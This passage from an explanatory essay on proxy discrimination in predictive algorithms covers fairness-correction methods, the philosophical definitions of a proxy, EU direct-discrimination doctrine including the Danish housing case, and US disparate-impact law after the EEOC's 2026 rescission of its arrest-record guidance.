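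Removing every input associated with race may leave a developer with no inputs at all. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, examined the kinds of inputs courts use to predict whether a defendant will miss a court date, including age, current charge, past convictions and past missed dates. In their New York City data, all of these inputs were associated with race.

### Averaging out race

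Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose a method that removes proxy effects but keeps more accuracy than deleting the contentious inputs. The developer includes the protected attribute, A, when fitting the model:

Y = a + bX + cA + error

When making predictions, the developer replaces each person's A with the population average, Ā:

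Ŷ = a + bX + cĀ

The first equation includes A, so X does not have to stand in for it. The coefficient b therefore has the value it would have in a model that uses race. In the second equation, everyone receives the same amount, cĀ, whatever their group.

Yang and Dobbie give an example with 100 invented defendants, half of them Black. Eight in ten Black defendants and three in ten white defendants have a criminal record. A record raises the predicted chance of missing court by 71 percentage points if the model leaves out race, but by 54 points if the first equation includes it. They also trained the model on white defendants only and applied it to everyone.

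| Method | Average predicted risk, white defendants | Average predicted risk, Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Use race | 20% | 80% |
| Leave race out | 32% | 67% |
| Average race out | 37% | 64% |
| Train on white defendants only | 20% | 53% |

The figures in the first row are also the actual rates of missing court. Averaging out race therefore makes the scores miscalibrated, because they predict 64% for a group in which 80% miss court. This would be an improvement if the records overstated how often Black defendants miss court. If the records were right, a court that used the scores to decide who needed a reminder or a lift would underestimate how many Black defendants needed one.

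Yang and Dobbie then tested the approach on 264,379 New York cases of Black and white men released before trial between 2008 and 2013. Black defendants were 3.5 percentage points more likely to miss court than white defendants with the same values for the other inputs. Leaving out race changed the other weights only slightly. A drink-driving charge, which was more common among white defendants, lowered the predicted risk by 7.2 points instead of 6.4, and being ten years older lowered it by 2.8 points instead of 2.6. The weight on each previously missed court date stayed at about 2.4 points.

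A rough calculation from Yang and Dobbie's published averages and weights gives a racial gap in predicted risk of 2.4 points with race left out and 2.1 points with race averaged out. The actual gap was about 6 points. Yang and Dobbie conclude that their two methods would substantially reduce the number of Black defendants detained. Because the scores change so little, the size of that reduction must depend heavily on how many defendants are close to the court's threshold.

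### Correcting the inputs

A developer can also alter the inputs before training. *An algorithm for removing sensitive information* (2017), which deals with predicting recidivism, describes a method by Michael Feldman and colleagues that "repairs" the data and lets the user choose how much of the difference between groups to leave. The method keeps each person's rank within their own group. After a full repair, someone with more arrests than 80% of white defendants has the same arrest value as someone with more arrests than 80% of Black defendants. This removes all of the difference between the groups, including any part that reflects differences in conduct.

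Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, try to keep the part that reflects conduct. For each input X, they fit

X = μ + ΓA + ψY* + error

where Y* records whether the defendant would miss court or be arrested again if released. Γ is the racial gap in the input among people with the same Y*. They then replace X with X − ΓA. If Black defendants have on average 0.5 more past convictions than white defendants with the same Y*, the method subtracts 0.5 from every Black defendant's total. It needs each defendant's race at the time of scoring, whereas averaging out race needs it only during training.

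Nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if they had been released. Arnold and colleagues estimate this from differences between bail judges in New York, where cases are assigned to judges almost at random. Suppose that among judges who release 70% of defendants, 24% of those released go on to miss court or be arrested, and that this figure is 26% for judges who release 80% and 28% for judges who release 90%. If the trend continues, the figure would be 30% if all defendants were released.

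A conventional model gave Black defendants scores 2.5 percentage points, or 8%, higher than it gave white defendants with the same Y*. The corrected model eliminated this gap and reduced the mean squared error by 12.1%. Arnold and colleagues call this a rare "free lunch". But the gain in accuracy came from accounting for the missing outcomes of detained defendants, which a developer could do without correcting the racial gap. Y* also includes new arrests, so two people with the same Y* may still have behaved differently.

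Sharma proposes correcting the proxy with an "adjuster" that uses race only during training. The adjuster calculates a correction for each person from the other inputs and adds it to the proxy. It is trained to reduce the group's share in the range of proxy values that most reveals race, while keeping the corrections small.

In the Californian data, the test flagged education as a proxy for the census category "some other race", because people in that category made up an unusually large share of those without a high school diploma. The next table compares several ways of treating education.

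| Version of education | Highest group share in any region | Gain in AUC over deleting education |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.4% | 0.0102 |
| Light adjustment | 24.0% | 0.0091 |
| Heavy adjustment | 14.0% | 0.0052 |
| Random noise added | 25.6% | 0.0011 |

The adjusted versions keep 51% to 89% of the accuracy that deletion would lose, which is much better than adding noise. But a flexible model can learn to undo the correction, because the correction depends only on inputs that the model also receives. If the adjuster adds two years of schooling for everyone in one occupation, a model that also receives occupation can subtract them again. Taken together, the adjusted data contain as much information about race as the originals. The test does not detect this because it checks one input at a time.

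Sharma suggests that a similar adjustment could rewrite a user's dialect before a language model processes the text, but notes that researchers have done little to check whether this preserves the meaning.

### Constraining the decisions

A fairness constraint keeps the inputs unchanged and requires the model's decisions to satisfy a chosen measure, such as demographic parity. In the diabetes study, demographic parity would mean screening the same share of every group, so some white patients would get unnecessary tests and some Asian patients would miss tests they needed. Equalising error rates would cause much the same mistakes.

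The effects are harder to judge when the label may be wrong. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* describes an earlier study by Leying Zou and Warut Khern-am-nuai of US mortgage applications from 2019. A fairness constraint reduced the racial gap in approval rates from 17.4 to 1.5 percentage points. Approvals rose from 4,722 to 12,494 for Black applicants and from 148,611 to 157,679 for other applicants. Accuracy fell by about 3 points overall and by almost 15 points for Black applicants.

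But the label recorded lenders' decisions, so "accuracy" here means agreement with those lenders. The constrained model loses accuracy whenever it approves someone a lender refused, whether or not that person would have repaid, and these data cannot show which refused applicants would have repaid.

A correction to a model can fail on new cases, as it did in Amsterdam. The city built a model called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications its staff should investigate. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reported in 2025 that the first version wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones. The city reweighted the training data, which reduced this gap in tests, and in 2023 it tried the model on live applications.

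In the pilot, the bias reversed, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. It was also no better than the city's caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation, and the city abandoned it. One possible reason for these results is that the model had learned from people whom staff had already chosen to investigate, who may have differed from applicants in general. Balancing errors between groups in one dataset does not guarantee that they will be balanced in another.

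### Is the cost of fairness overstated?

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) makes the best-known argument that fairness constraints harm public safety. If a court already detains everyone above the best risk threshold, any constraint that changes its decisions will make it release someone above the threshold or detain someone below it.

In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Ignacio Cofone and Warut Khern-am-nuai argue that the accuracy lost by making algorithms fairer is partly an illusion, because researchers measure accuracy against biased arrest data. They trained models on ProPublica's COMPAS data, constrained them in two ways, and compared the predictions with what happened to 1,244 people over two years, counting Black and other defendants separately.

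| | No constraint (first test) | Equal decision rates | No constraint (second test) | Equal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 300 | 23 | 431 | 219 |
| Rated high risk but did not reoffend | 90 | 3 | 141 | 39 |
| Rated low risk but reoffended | 231 | 421 | 151 | 261 |
| Correct predictions | 923 (74%) | 820 (66%) | 952 (77%) | 944 (76%) |

"Reoffended" here still means that the police made a new arrest. The first constraint equalised decision rates by rating only 2% of people as high risk, so a court would have little need for the model. The second constraint reduced correct predictions by only eight, but it rated about half as many people as high risk. As a result, it missed 110 more people who were later rearrested and wrongly labelled 102 fewer who were not. Much of the change comes from treating everyone more leniently. A better test of the constraint would keep the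 number of high-risk ratings the same.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also estimate that being Black raises a person's COMPAS score by 12% to 19%. They reweight or match people so that Black defendants resemble the others, and attribute the remaining difference to race. This works only if they have included everything else that affects the score and differs by race. They say they controlled for criminal history, socioeconomic status and location, but the variables they list include no criminal record, income or home address. The estimate may therefore include the effect of prior arrests, an input whose meaning is disputed. The list also includes a recommended supervision level, which probably depends on the COMPAS score. Controlling for a consequence of the score can distort the estimate in either direction.

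The paper's claim that AI amplifies bias has a similar weakness. Black defendants were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high score in the data, and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions. But the model was predicting COMPAS scores, so the result shows that this second model exaggerated the gap in those scores, not that COMPAS exaggerated the gap in arrests. Turning probabilities into yes-or-no predictions can exaggerate a gap by itself. If 60% of one group and 40% of another have high scores, a model using only group membership will predict a high score for everyone in the first group and nobody in the second.

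The general argument still holds despite these problems, because lower agreement with biased arrests does not in itself harm society. But the experiment can't show that a constrained model predicts crime better, because it also tests the predictions against arrests. A constraint corrects for bias in the label only if it moves scores in the right direction and by about the right amount. Demographic parity would do this if the groups offended at equal rates. The arrest data described earlier suggest that drug offences and violent crime need different corrections, which a single constraint on "any new arrest" cannot provide.

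### Less discriminatory alternatives

A developer may reduce a gap between groups without losing accuracy by choosing a different model. Emily Black and colleagues, whom Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite, argue that there are almost always several equally accurate models, and that some will treat groups more equally than others. To find one, a developer trains many models with different inputs or settings, discards those that are too inaccurate, and picks the one with the smallest gap. Some lenders use adversarial debiasing, which trains a second model to predict each applicant's group from the first model's predictions, and penalises the first model when the second is accurate.

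The developer then needs to check the chosen model on new data. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of 10 percentage points, and each measured gap has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the errors are independent, the smallest measured gap will be about 7.5 points on average, even though that model's true gap is still 10 points.

People also disagree about how much accuracy an alternative may lose. Sharma notes an argument that lenders need not adopt an alternative that fails to meet their business objective. Lenders could define that objective strictly enough to rule out most alternatives. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* suggests that lawmakers could gradually set caps on how much proxy power a model may have. Under its proposal, plaintiffs would be left to find alternatives, provided they can get data to test the model.

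When the label is rearrest, "equally accurate" means equally good at predicting arrests. A search for equally accurate models may therefore discard one that would predict offending better, as the simulation by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrates.

### Can a correction reach the source of the inequality?

Mayson doubts that any of these changes to a model's inputs address the real problem, which is that the model predicts arrests. Adjusting the outputs does not solve the problem either, because nobody knows how large the error in the arrest data is. She also does not recommend returning to judges' predictions, which draw on the same unequal past.

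She proposes predicting serious crime instead of arrests in general, or not predicting at all where the data can't support it. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission partly did this when it decided that it could not predict violence accurately enough to give judges the scores.

Mayson is right that no choice of inputs can repair a bad label, but she understates how much correcting the inputs can help when the label is good. In the example of two districts, even a model trained on actual reoffending wrongly flagged twice the share of people in the heavily policed district as in the other. The method of Arnold and colleagues is designed to remove such gaps between people who would behave the same way. It needs a trustworthy record of behaviour, and a missed court date comes closer to that than an arrest does.

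Mayson also proposes that courts respond to risk with support instead of detention wherever possible, which would make a mistaken high score less harmful. Someone would still have to decide who gets the support. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues consider a programme that pays for defendants' rides to court in Boston, where Black residents tend to live further from the courthouse, so their rides cost more. With a fixed budget, the programme would prevent the most missed court dates by spending more on white defendants. Offering rides to equal shares of both groups would mean more missed dates, each of which can lead to an arrest warrant and days or weeks in jail.

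## When is acting on a proxy the same as acting on the protected attribute?

A developer who corrects a proxy usually assumes that using it was wrong. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about when using a proxy is wrong, and three invented cases illustrate the disagreement.

In the excluding postcode case, a lender refuses applicants from certain postcodes because it wants to keep out Black customers. In the patrol-driven count case, a court scores defendants by their past arrests. Everyone in the city offends equally often, but police patrol some areas more heavily, so past arrests predict rearrest only because they indicate where someone lives. In the conduct-driven count case, another court uses the same score in a city where police catch the same share of offenders everywhere. Past arrests there predict rearrest because people who offended before tend to offend again.

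In all three cases, Black people do worse on average. Real arrest records reflect both police patrols and people's conduct, but the theories are easier to compare when the two are considered separately.

### Intent

On the simplest view, using a proxy amounts to using race only if someone chose the proxy because of its link to race. US constitutional law uses this kind of test. Massachusetts once gave military veterans a lifetime preference for state jobs, when 97.7% of veterans were men. In *Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court held that this would count as treating women differently because of their sex only if the legislature had adopted the preference "because of" its effect on women, not just in spite of it. By this test, the lender acts on race but the two courts do not.

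In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, Hellman (2025) points out that on this view learning algorithms would almost never use proxies, because hardly anyone instructs them to look for them. Good intentions are also a problem for this view. A university might favour applicants whose parents did not go to college because it hopes to admit more Black and Latino students. A July 2025 memorandum from the US Attorney General treats neutral criteria as unlawful whether they are chosen to help a racial group or to harm one. US law has not settled whether an intention like the university's is enough to make a criterion a proxy.

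Thomsen, in *Three lessons for and from algorithmic discrimination*, argues that intent matters to whether choosing a rule is discriminatory, but not to whether the rule itself is. For example, an employer who wants to avoid hiring women might prefer applicants with schools and hobbies he thinks are more common among men. If his ideas are out of date and the policy does not disadvantage women, he still discriminated when he chose it.

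Thomsen then compares four hiring models. Two use gender as an input, and two use only inputs that predict job performance because they correlate with gender. In each pair, one employer wants to exclude women and the other does not know that the model will do so. Thomsen argues that a model that uses gender discriminates directly and a model that uses only the correlated inputs discriminates indirectly, whatever the employer wanted. On this view, the lender discriminated directly when it chose the postcodes, but the postcode rule and both arrest counts discriminate indirectly.

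Separating the choice from the rule is useful, but the four models do not prove much. Thomsen assumes that using group membership as an input is direct discrimination and that using a correlated input is not, so a defender of the intent test can reject that assumption.

The argument against ranking direct discrimination as worse than indirect discrimination is stronger. Suppose every input runs from 0 to 1. One model gives gender a weight of 2 and another input a weight of 100. A second model leaves gender out but gives a weight of 5,000 to an input that correlates with it. Gender can move the first model's score by at most 2 points, while the correlated input can almost entirely determine the second model's result. Thomsen concedes that a proxy would not normally outweigh gender itself if both models predicted the same outcome as accurately as possible. Even so, nobody can tell how much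 a group loses just from knowing whether the discrimination was direct.

### The source of the predictive power

Prince and Schwarcz define proxy discrimination as a practice that harms a protected group and whose usefulness derives "at least in part" from that harm. A lender that uses postcodes to exclude Black customers meets this definition because the postcodes are useful to it for that exclusion. A practice can also meet it unintentionally, if the input predicts the outcome by standing in for the protected attribute.

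They describe three ways in which this happens. The attribute may cause the outcome, as the gene for Huntington's disease causes illness. It may stand in for something that nobody can yet measure well, as sex does for careful driving in car insurance. Or it may stand in for something measurable that the model has no data on. If a job requires height and the model has data on neither height nor sex, it might use an applicant's Netflix viewing to infer sex, and sex to infer height. Better data would end the third kind but not the first, and sensors that record sudden braking may gradually end the second.

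On this account, the conduct-driven count is not a proxy for race. It separates people who are likely to offend from those who are not, and it would do so just as well among people of one race.

An arrest count driven by patrols is a harder case. Suppose a city has equal numbers of Black and white people and two areas of equal size. Police arrest 50% of residents each year in one area and 10% in the other, solely because of differences in patrols. People with an arrest last year have a 43% chance of another this year, compared with 24% for people without one.

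If everyone in the heavily patrolled area is Black and everyone in the other area is white, a past arrest no longer helps predict another once the model takes race into account, because people of the same race face the same patrols. The arrest count is then a proxy for race. But if 80% of Black people and 20% of white people live in the heavily patrolled area, a past arrest still raises the chance of another from 38% to 48% among Black people and from 15% to 32% among white people.

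Prince and Schwarcz give no clear answer for the mixed city. Race accounts for some of the count's predictive power, which seems to satisfy "at least in part". But they test their own examples by asking whether an input would stop predicting once the model controlled for the attribute, and the count would still predict. Hellman reads them as requiring the predictive power to come only from the attribute, and objects that ordinary redlining would then fall outside their definition. A postcode still predicts default after a lender controls for race because it also reflects wealth and income.

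### A cluster of definitions

Tschantz breaks the competing definitions down into a few elements: the input reveals something about the protected attribute, the model uses the input, the model does not use the attribute itself, and the decisions differ between groups. Other elements concern why these things happen, such as whether the model uses the input because it reveals the attribute.

All three cases have the first four elements, so a definition based only on those elements cannot distinguish between them. Under Datta and colleagues' test of association and influence, for instance, even the conduct-driven count is a proxy if its association with the protected attribute is strong enough.

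Defining a proxy as anything that reveals information about a protected attribute is too broad. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for the variant that causes sickle cell anaemia. The variant is more common in some racial groups, so the test reveals something about race, but a doctor who uses it to predict the disease is not using it as a stand-in for race. Other definitions are too narrow, such as one that requires the attribute to cause the proxy. In another of Tschantz's examples, an employer who wants to avoid workers with high medical costs asks applicants whether they are willing to gather shopping carts. The question is an effective proxy even though low medical costs do not cause that willingness, because good health causes both.

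Tschantz concludes that no single definition of "proxy discrimination" is the correct one and that the term covers a group of related concerns. Kraemer's definition, which Skeem and Lowenkamp relied on when they called criminal history a mediator rather than a proxy, is one of several. A law that banned everything covered by any of these definitions would ban nearly all classification.

### Hellman's moral question

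Hellman also finds several descriptive definitions plausible, and argues that the interesting question is moral. On this view, calling an input a proxy for race, in the sense that matters, means saying that people should treat its use like the use of race. Anyone using it would then have to meet the same high standard of justification, though the use might still be permissible.

Whether an input deserves this treatment depends on two further questions. The first is whether discrimination depends on the decision-maker's own reasons or on what caused the decision. Suppose an employer sincerely rejects race as a reason but unconsciously rates a Black applicant lower because of it. He has discriminated by race on the second view but not on the first. Only the second view leaves much room for proxies in machine learning, and Hellman accepts it.

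The second question is why the law protects some attributes and not others. Hellman answers that treating people differently by race or sex is especially likely to demean them. She therefore counts an input as a proxy if race or sex is among its causes and using it has a similar social meaning to using race or sex directly. Marking down graduates of Wellesley, a well-known women's college, meets this test. Favouring applicants whose parents did not go to college does not meet it, even if a university does so to admit more Black students. Refusing loans by postcode is a less clear case, but it plausibly meets the test because the public remembers redlining.

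The excluding postcode is thus probably a proxy for race on Hellman's account, though not because of the lender's motive. The two arrest counts would probably either both be proxies or both not be. An arrest count looks the same whether patrols or conduct produced it, so using it has the same social meaning in both cities. This is a drawback of the account, because the obvious objection to the patrol-driven count is that it is a misleading measure of how people behave, and that objection does not apply to the conduct-driven count.

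Gabbrielle Johnson's theory, which Hellman discusses, instead treats an input as a proxy if past discrimination against a group explains why the input picks out the people it does. The patrol-driven count would qualify if the pattern of patrols results from past discrimination. The conduct-driven count could also qualify if earlier discrimination left Black residents poorer and poverty led to more offending.

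### Race as a set of social facts

Lily Hu doubts that proxies are always separate from race. In a passage that Hellman quotes, Hu writes that certain correlations found by machine learning "disclose social facts that define the category 'Black'". On this view, living in a segregated district or attracting more police attention may be part of what it is to be Black in a given society, and a model that uses such a defining fact uses race itself.

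The excluding postcode and the patrol-driven count fit this description fairly well, but the conduct-driven count fits it badly, since it would be strange and insulting to treat a person's own offences as part of being Black. Hu includes only "certain correlations", so the view needs a way to decide which social facts belong to the category. Otherwise, almost any input that differs between groups would count as race, and indirect discrimination would no longer be a separate idea.

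Hellman argues that it often makes no practical difference whether a trait is a proxy for a protected attribute or part of it. An employer who refuses to hire wheelchair users discriminates on the basis of disability either way. But the distinction could matter for race, because some social facts might count as part of race without meeting Hellman's test for a proxy.

### Facts and values

| What decides | Excluding postcode | Patrol-driven count | Conduct-driven count |
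|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Yes | No | No |
| The model's inputs alone | No, though choosing it was direct discrimination | No | No |
| Predictive power that comes from race | Yes | Yes if patrols follow race exactly, otherwise disputed | No |
| Strong association with race, plus use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Social meaning | Probably | Unclear | Unclear |
| A history of discrimination | Yes, if it explains who lives where | Yes, if it explains the patrols | Only if it explains the offending |
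| Race as a set of social facts | Probably | Probably | Probably not |

Everyone in this debate can condemn the lender, and even Thomsen finds the choice of postcodes directly discriminatory. Under most theories, acting on the conduct-driven arrest count also differs from acting on race. The main disagreement is about the patrol-driven count.

That division is partly factual. Researchers could in principle find out how much of a real arrest count comes from patrols, how closely patrols follow race and whether past discrimination shaped them. Better evidence on these points would sway people who hold the historical view or Prince and Schwarcz's view. It would not sway someone who thinks that only intent matters, because that person already accepts that a rule can harm a group unfairly without being a rule about race. Arrest data also can't settle whether a person should bear the consequences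 of offending that earlier injustice made more likely, because that is a disagreement about responsibility.

### "Inextricably linked" criteria in European law

European courts treat the use of a proxy as direct discrimination if the proxy is "inextricably linked" to a protected attribute, as pregnancy is to sex. Weerts and colleagues divide this doctrine into two tests for algorithms. The model must contain a criterion linked in this way to a protected attribute (proxy capacity), and that criterion must have led the model to treat someone less favourably (proxy use).

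How closely a proxy must match the protected attribute is uncertain. UK judges ask for exact correspondence, meaning everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the protected attribute. In *James v Eastleigh* (1990), a swimming pool let people in free once they reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. The rule disadvantaged only men aged 60 to 64, but it was still direct discrimination because everyone it disadvantaged was a man.

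The EU's Court of Justice has been more flexible, and does not require an exact match between the proxy and the protected attribute. In a 2021 judgment, it held that an employer's ban on all visible signs of political, philosophical or religious belief is not inextricably linked to a religion, because anyone may hold a belief. But it held that a ban on only large, conspicuous signs can be inextricably linked to a religion, because some religions require a head covering, even though the ban also affects people who wear large political badges.

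Weerts and colleagues think that in these cases the claimant can also say she would not have met the criterion but for her protected attribute. A woman would not be pregnant but for her sex, and a same-sex couple in a country that bars them from marrying could marry but for their sexual orientation. On this reading, direct discrimination requires a deterministic link between the criterion and the attribute, so a correlation, however strong, supports only a claim of indirect discrimination.

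In the 1994 US census data, for example, the column for family relationship has a mutual information of only 0.271 with sex, on a scale from 0 to 1, because most of its categories include many men and many women. But "husband" applies to 19,715 men and one woman, and "wife" to 2,328 women and three men. These two values are almost certainly inseparable from sex, because the words are gendered by definition.

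All 23 people in the data who were born in Laos are recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander. Weerts and colleagues doubt that a court would accept this link, partly because the group is so small. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), the Court of Justice also held that a person's country of birth does not by itself establish their ethnic origin.

Several inputs together can also reveal a protected attribute, as when a school and graduation date reveal a former pupil's sex. Location data could do the same, because a phone's position may show that its owner uses a women's toilet or attends a mosque. No court has yet decided how complicated a combination it would treat as equivalent to the attribute. A search through thousands of combinations will turn up some that match an attribute by chance.

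The proxy must then have had a significant influence on the result, though it need not be the main cause. It is not enough for the attribute to be part of the background. In one UK case, a manager dismissed an employee after their romantic relationship ended. The employee argued that she would not have been dismissed if she had not been a woman. The tribunal found that the reason for the dismissal was the breakup, not her sex.

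### Hidden proxies in recruitment

*Challenges of Direct Discrimination in Algorithmic Recruitment* (Parviainen, 2024), a study from the University of Turku in Finland, examines how far this doctrine applies in hiring. In one example, a real audit found that a CV-screening model had learned to favour applicants who were called Jared or had played lacrosse at high school.

Parviainen thinks that the preference for Jareds could be direct sex discrimination because it excludes almost every woman. Playing lacrosse is probably not linked closely enough to sex, since some women play it too. The argument about the name relies on rulings in which a criterion excluded a whole protected group, even though it also excluded other people. The other tests give the opposite answer. The applicants who lose out for not being called Jared include many men, so there is no exact correspondence between that group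 and women. Most women also could not say that they would have been called Jared but for their sex. The Court of Justice has not said which approach applies to a case like this.

A system built on a large language model might score a video interview on a mixture of eye movements, background noise, browser version and the time the applicant took. Unless someone can identify the criterion the system uses, nobody can show that it is inextricably linked to sex.

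Parviainen therefore turns to *CHEZ* (2015), in which a Bulgarian electricity company put meters out of residents' reach in mostly Roma districts, citing tampering and illegal connections. The Court of Justice held that this could be direct discrimination if ethnic origin determined the company's decision. A job applicant might similarly argue that sex determined a model's scores because the model learned from past decisions that favoured men. The applicant would not have to name the proxy. Parviainen admits that this may read the ruling too broadly. Nearly all real hiring data reflect past inequality, so the argument could make almost any model trained on such data suspect.

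### The Danish housing law

The most prominent recent test of the doctrine was the case about Denmark's public housing law. The law first identifies estates that do badly on measures such as unemployment, crime, education and income. Of these, only estates where "non-Western" residents have long been the majority become "transformation areas", formerly called "hard ghettos", and have to cut their family housing. Two equally deprived estates can therefore be treated differently because of their share of "non-Western" residents.

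Tenants in Slagelse and Copenhagen challenged the termination of their leases and the development plans for their estates. The High Court of Eastern Denmark asked the Court of Justice whether "non-Western" is an ethnic criterion and, if so, whether the law discriminates directly or indirectly.

The category covers more than a hundred nationalities with no shared ethnicity, but Tamara Ćapeta, the Advocate General who advised the court in February 2025, concluded that the law still discriminates directly. As *Race Discrimination and Access to Public Housing* explains, she reasoned that what unites these people is the Danish legislature's belief that they lack the characteristics of "Westerners".

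The court's Grand Chamber ruled in December 2025 that either kind of discrimination was possible, and left the Danish court to decide. Atalay (2026), in *When Context Disappears*, notes that the court gave the interpretation of Danish law as its reason for doing so, but still explained how the Danish court could reach an answer. According to EU Law Analysis (2026), the court repeated much of the Advocate General's reasoning but did not fully adopt her opinion.

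The ruling makes it harder for a government or company to avoid the Race Equality Directive by using a broad label that names no particular ethnic group. It is less useful for ordinary proxies such as postcodes and arrests, because the Danish law counts people by their own or their family's origin, which is much closer to ethnicity than anything in a typical credit or crime data set.

### Why the label matters

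Whether discrimination is classed as direct or indirect matters because an organisation can generally justify only the indirect kind. For example, an employer may be able to require warehouse staff to hold a forklift certificate, even if few women have one.

Suppose a European employer screened applicants by postcode to exclude an ethnic group. People of other origins live in those postcodes too, so postcode and ethnic origin might not be inextricably linked, but *CHEZ* would support a finding of direct discrimination because the employer chose the criterion on the basis of ethnic origin. An employer who counted arrests without any such aim would probably face only a claim of indirect discrimination, because the link between arrests and ethnic origin is statistical. Many people in every ethnic group have no arrests, and some have several.

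The employer could then try to justify the count, though later arrests would be weak evidence for it if the same patrols produced them.

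## What can be proved in law at the end of 2026?

In the United States, an applicant rejected because of an arrest record can still sue for disparate impact, although federal agencies are withdrawing from such cases. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act divides the burden of proof between the applicant and the employer, and disputes about who must prove what now arise throughout the subject.

### The steps of a US claim

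Suppose a warehouse company rejects everyone with two or more arrests. Of 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants, it rejects 400 and 200.

The claimant must show that the company "uses a particular employment practice that causes a disparate impact". Here 60% of Black applicants and 80% of white applicants pass, a ratio of 0.75, which is below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. The groups are too large for chance to plausibly explain the gap.

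A gap in the workforce as a whole would not be enough to prove indirect bias. In *Wards Cove* (1989), most of an Alaskan company's salmon cannery workers were nonwhite and most of its other workers were white. The Supreme Court held that the workers who sued had to identify the specific practice that produced the difference.

Measuring how much arrests contribute to a disparity is easy with a fixed rule about arrests, but harder with a model. Suppose the company replaces its rule with a model that combines arrests, postcode and work history, and the pass rates stay at 60% and 80%. If an expert sets everyone's arrest count to zero and changes nothing else, the rates become 76% and 84%, so arrests seem to account for 12 of the 20 points. If the expert instead retrains the model without arrests, postcode gains weight and the rates become 70% and 83%, so arrests seem to account for only 7 points.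 Title VII does not specify which comparison to use. It lets a claimant challenge a decision process as a whole if its elements cannot be separated for analysis, and claimants would probably prefer to challenge a complicated model that way.

If the claimant succeeds, the employer must show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Under *Wards Cove*, the claimant had the burden of persuading the court on this point, but Congress moved it to the employer in 1991.

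Employers usually meet this burden with a validation study. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, accept evidence that a requirement predicts performance, that it samples the work, or that it measures a trait the job needs. Only the first kind suits an arrest screen well. The company would need to show, for instance, that employees with arrest records steal more stock or that it dismisses them more often for misconduct. A company that has always rejected such people has no work records to compare, and later arrests would be a poor substitute for them.

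Even a job-related practice is unlawful if the claimant shows that the company refuses to adopt an effective alternative with a smaller impact. The alternative might be to reject only people with a recent conviction for theft. If that excluded 60 of 1,000 Black applicants and 40 of 1,000 white applicants, the pass rates would be 94% and 96%. The claimant would also have to show that the narrower rule prevents theft of stock as well as the old one. An outsider can seldom do that, or search for a better model, without the company's data.

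### The guidance on arrest records

The EEOC, the federal commission that enforces Title VII, used to explain how these steps applied to criminal records. Its 2012 guidance said that an arrest does not establish that someone committed a crime, so an employer should not reject an applicant for an arrest alone. The employer could act on the conduct behind the arrest if it made the person unfit for the job. For convictions, the guidance recommended considering how serious the offence was, how long ago it happened and the nature of the work.

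The EEOC rescinded its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records on 28 October 2026 by two votes to one, with Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal dissenting (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). According to the EEOC, the decision took effect immediately and did not revive the older policy statements that the 2012 guidance had replaced. Employers may keep any lawful practices they adopted because of the guidance.

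The rescission leaves the law that the guidance interpreted in place, so an applicant can still rely on Title VII and on the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs*. Before the vote, attorneys quoted in Law360's *3 Things To Know If EEOC Ditches Criminal History Guidance* warned that employers who ask about criminal histories would still face legal risk without the guidance.

### The Justice Department's opinion

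In February 2026, the commission's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the commission applied them. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, answered on 9 June in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The office concluded that the commission's guidelines were unconstitutional and that Title VII itself is constitutional only if read much more narrowly.

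The office starts from the constitutional right to equal protection, which forbids the government to discriminate deliberately but does not guarantee equal results. Almost any hiring requirement affects some groups more than others. If an employer can be held liable for that difference, it has a reason to adjust its decisions by race until the difference disappears. The office argues that the government cannot push employers into discrimination that would be unlawful if the government did it.

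Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven's fire department discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others and the city feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself intentional discrimination, because the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost one. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote separately that the Court would one day have to decide whether disparate-impact law was constitutional, and suggested that it might survive as a way to "smoke out" hidden intent.

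The office adopts that suggestion. It also relies on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited liability under part of the Voting Rights Act to circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The office would "update" *Griggs* in the same way. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reads this as a request that the Supreme Court make that change.

| Issue | Under Title VII as the commission had applied it | On the office's reading |
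|---|---|---|
| Cause | The claimant links the gap to a particular practice, though the guidelines also expect employers to look for the cause | The claimant must allege specific facts about the cause from the start and rule out outside factors |
| Business necessity | The employer proves that the practice is job related, usually with a validation study | The practice only has to serve a valid purpose rationally, and courts presume that common requirements do |
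| Alternative | The claimant identifies an effective practice with a smaller impact | The claimant must prove that it works equally well, and loses if its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable |

The office presumes that background checks, aptitude tests and high school diplomas, among other requirements, are job related. A company that screens applicants for arrests would no longer need to show that people with arrests perform worse. It could say that it wanted trustworthy staff and that arrests are plausibly related to trustworthiness. Earl Gregory would probably have lost under this standard.

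The stricter test of cause could also help the company, which might argue that the police, not its screen, produced the racial gap in arrests. But the same argument could be made about *Griggs*, where unequal schooling had led to the gap in diplomas. In both cases, the employer's rule turned an existing difference between the groups into lost jobs.

### Is the opinion right?

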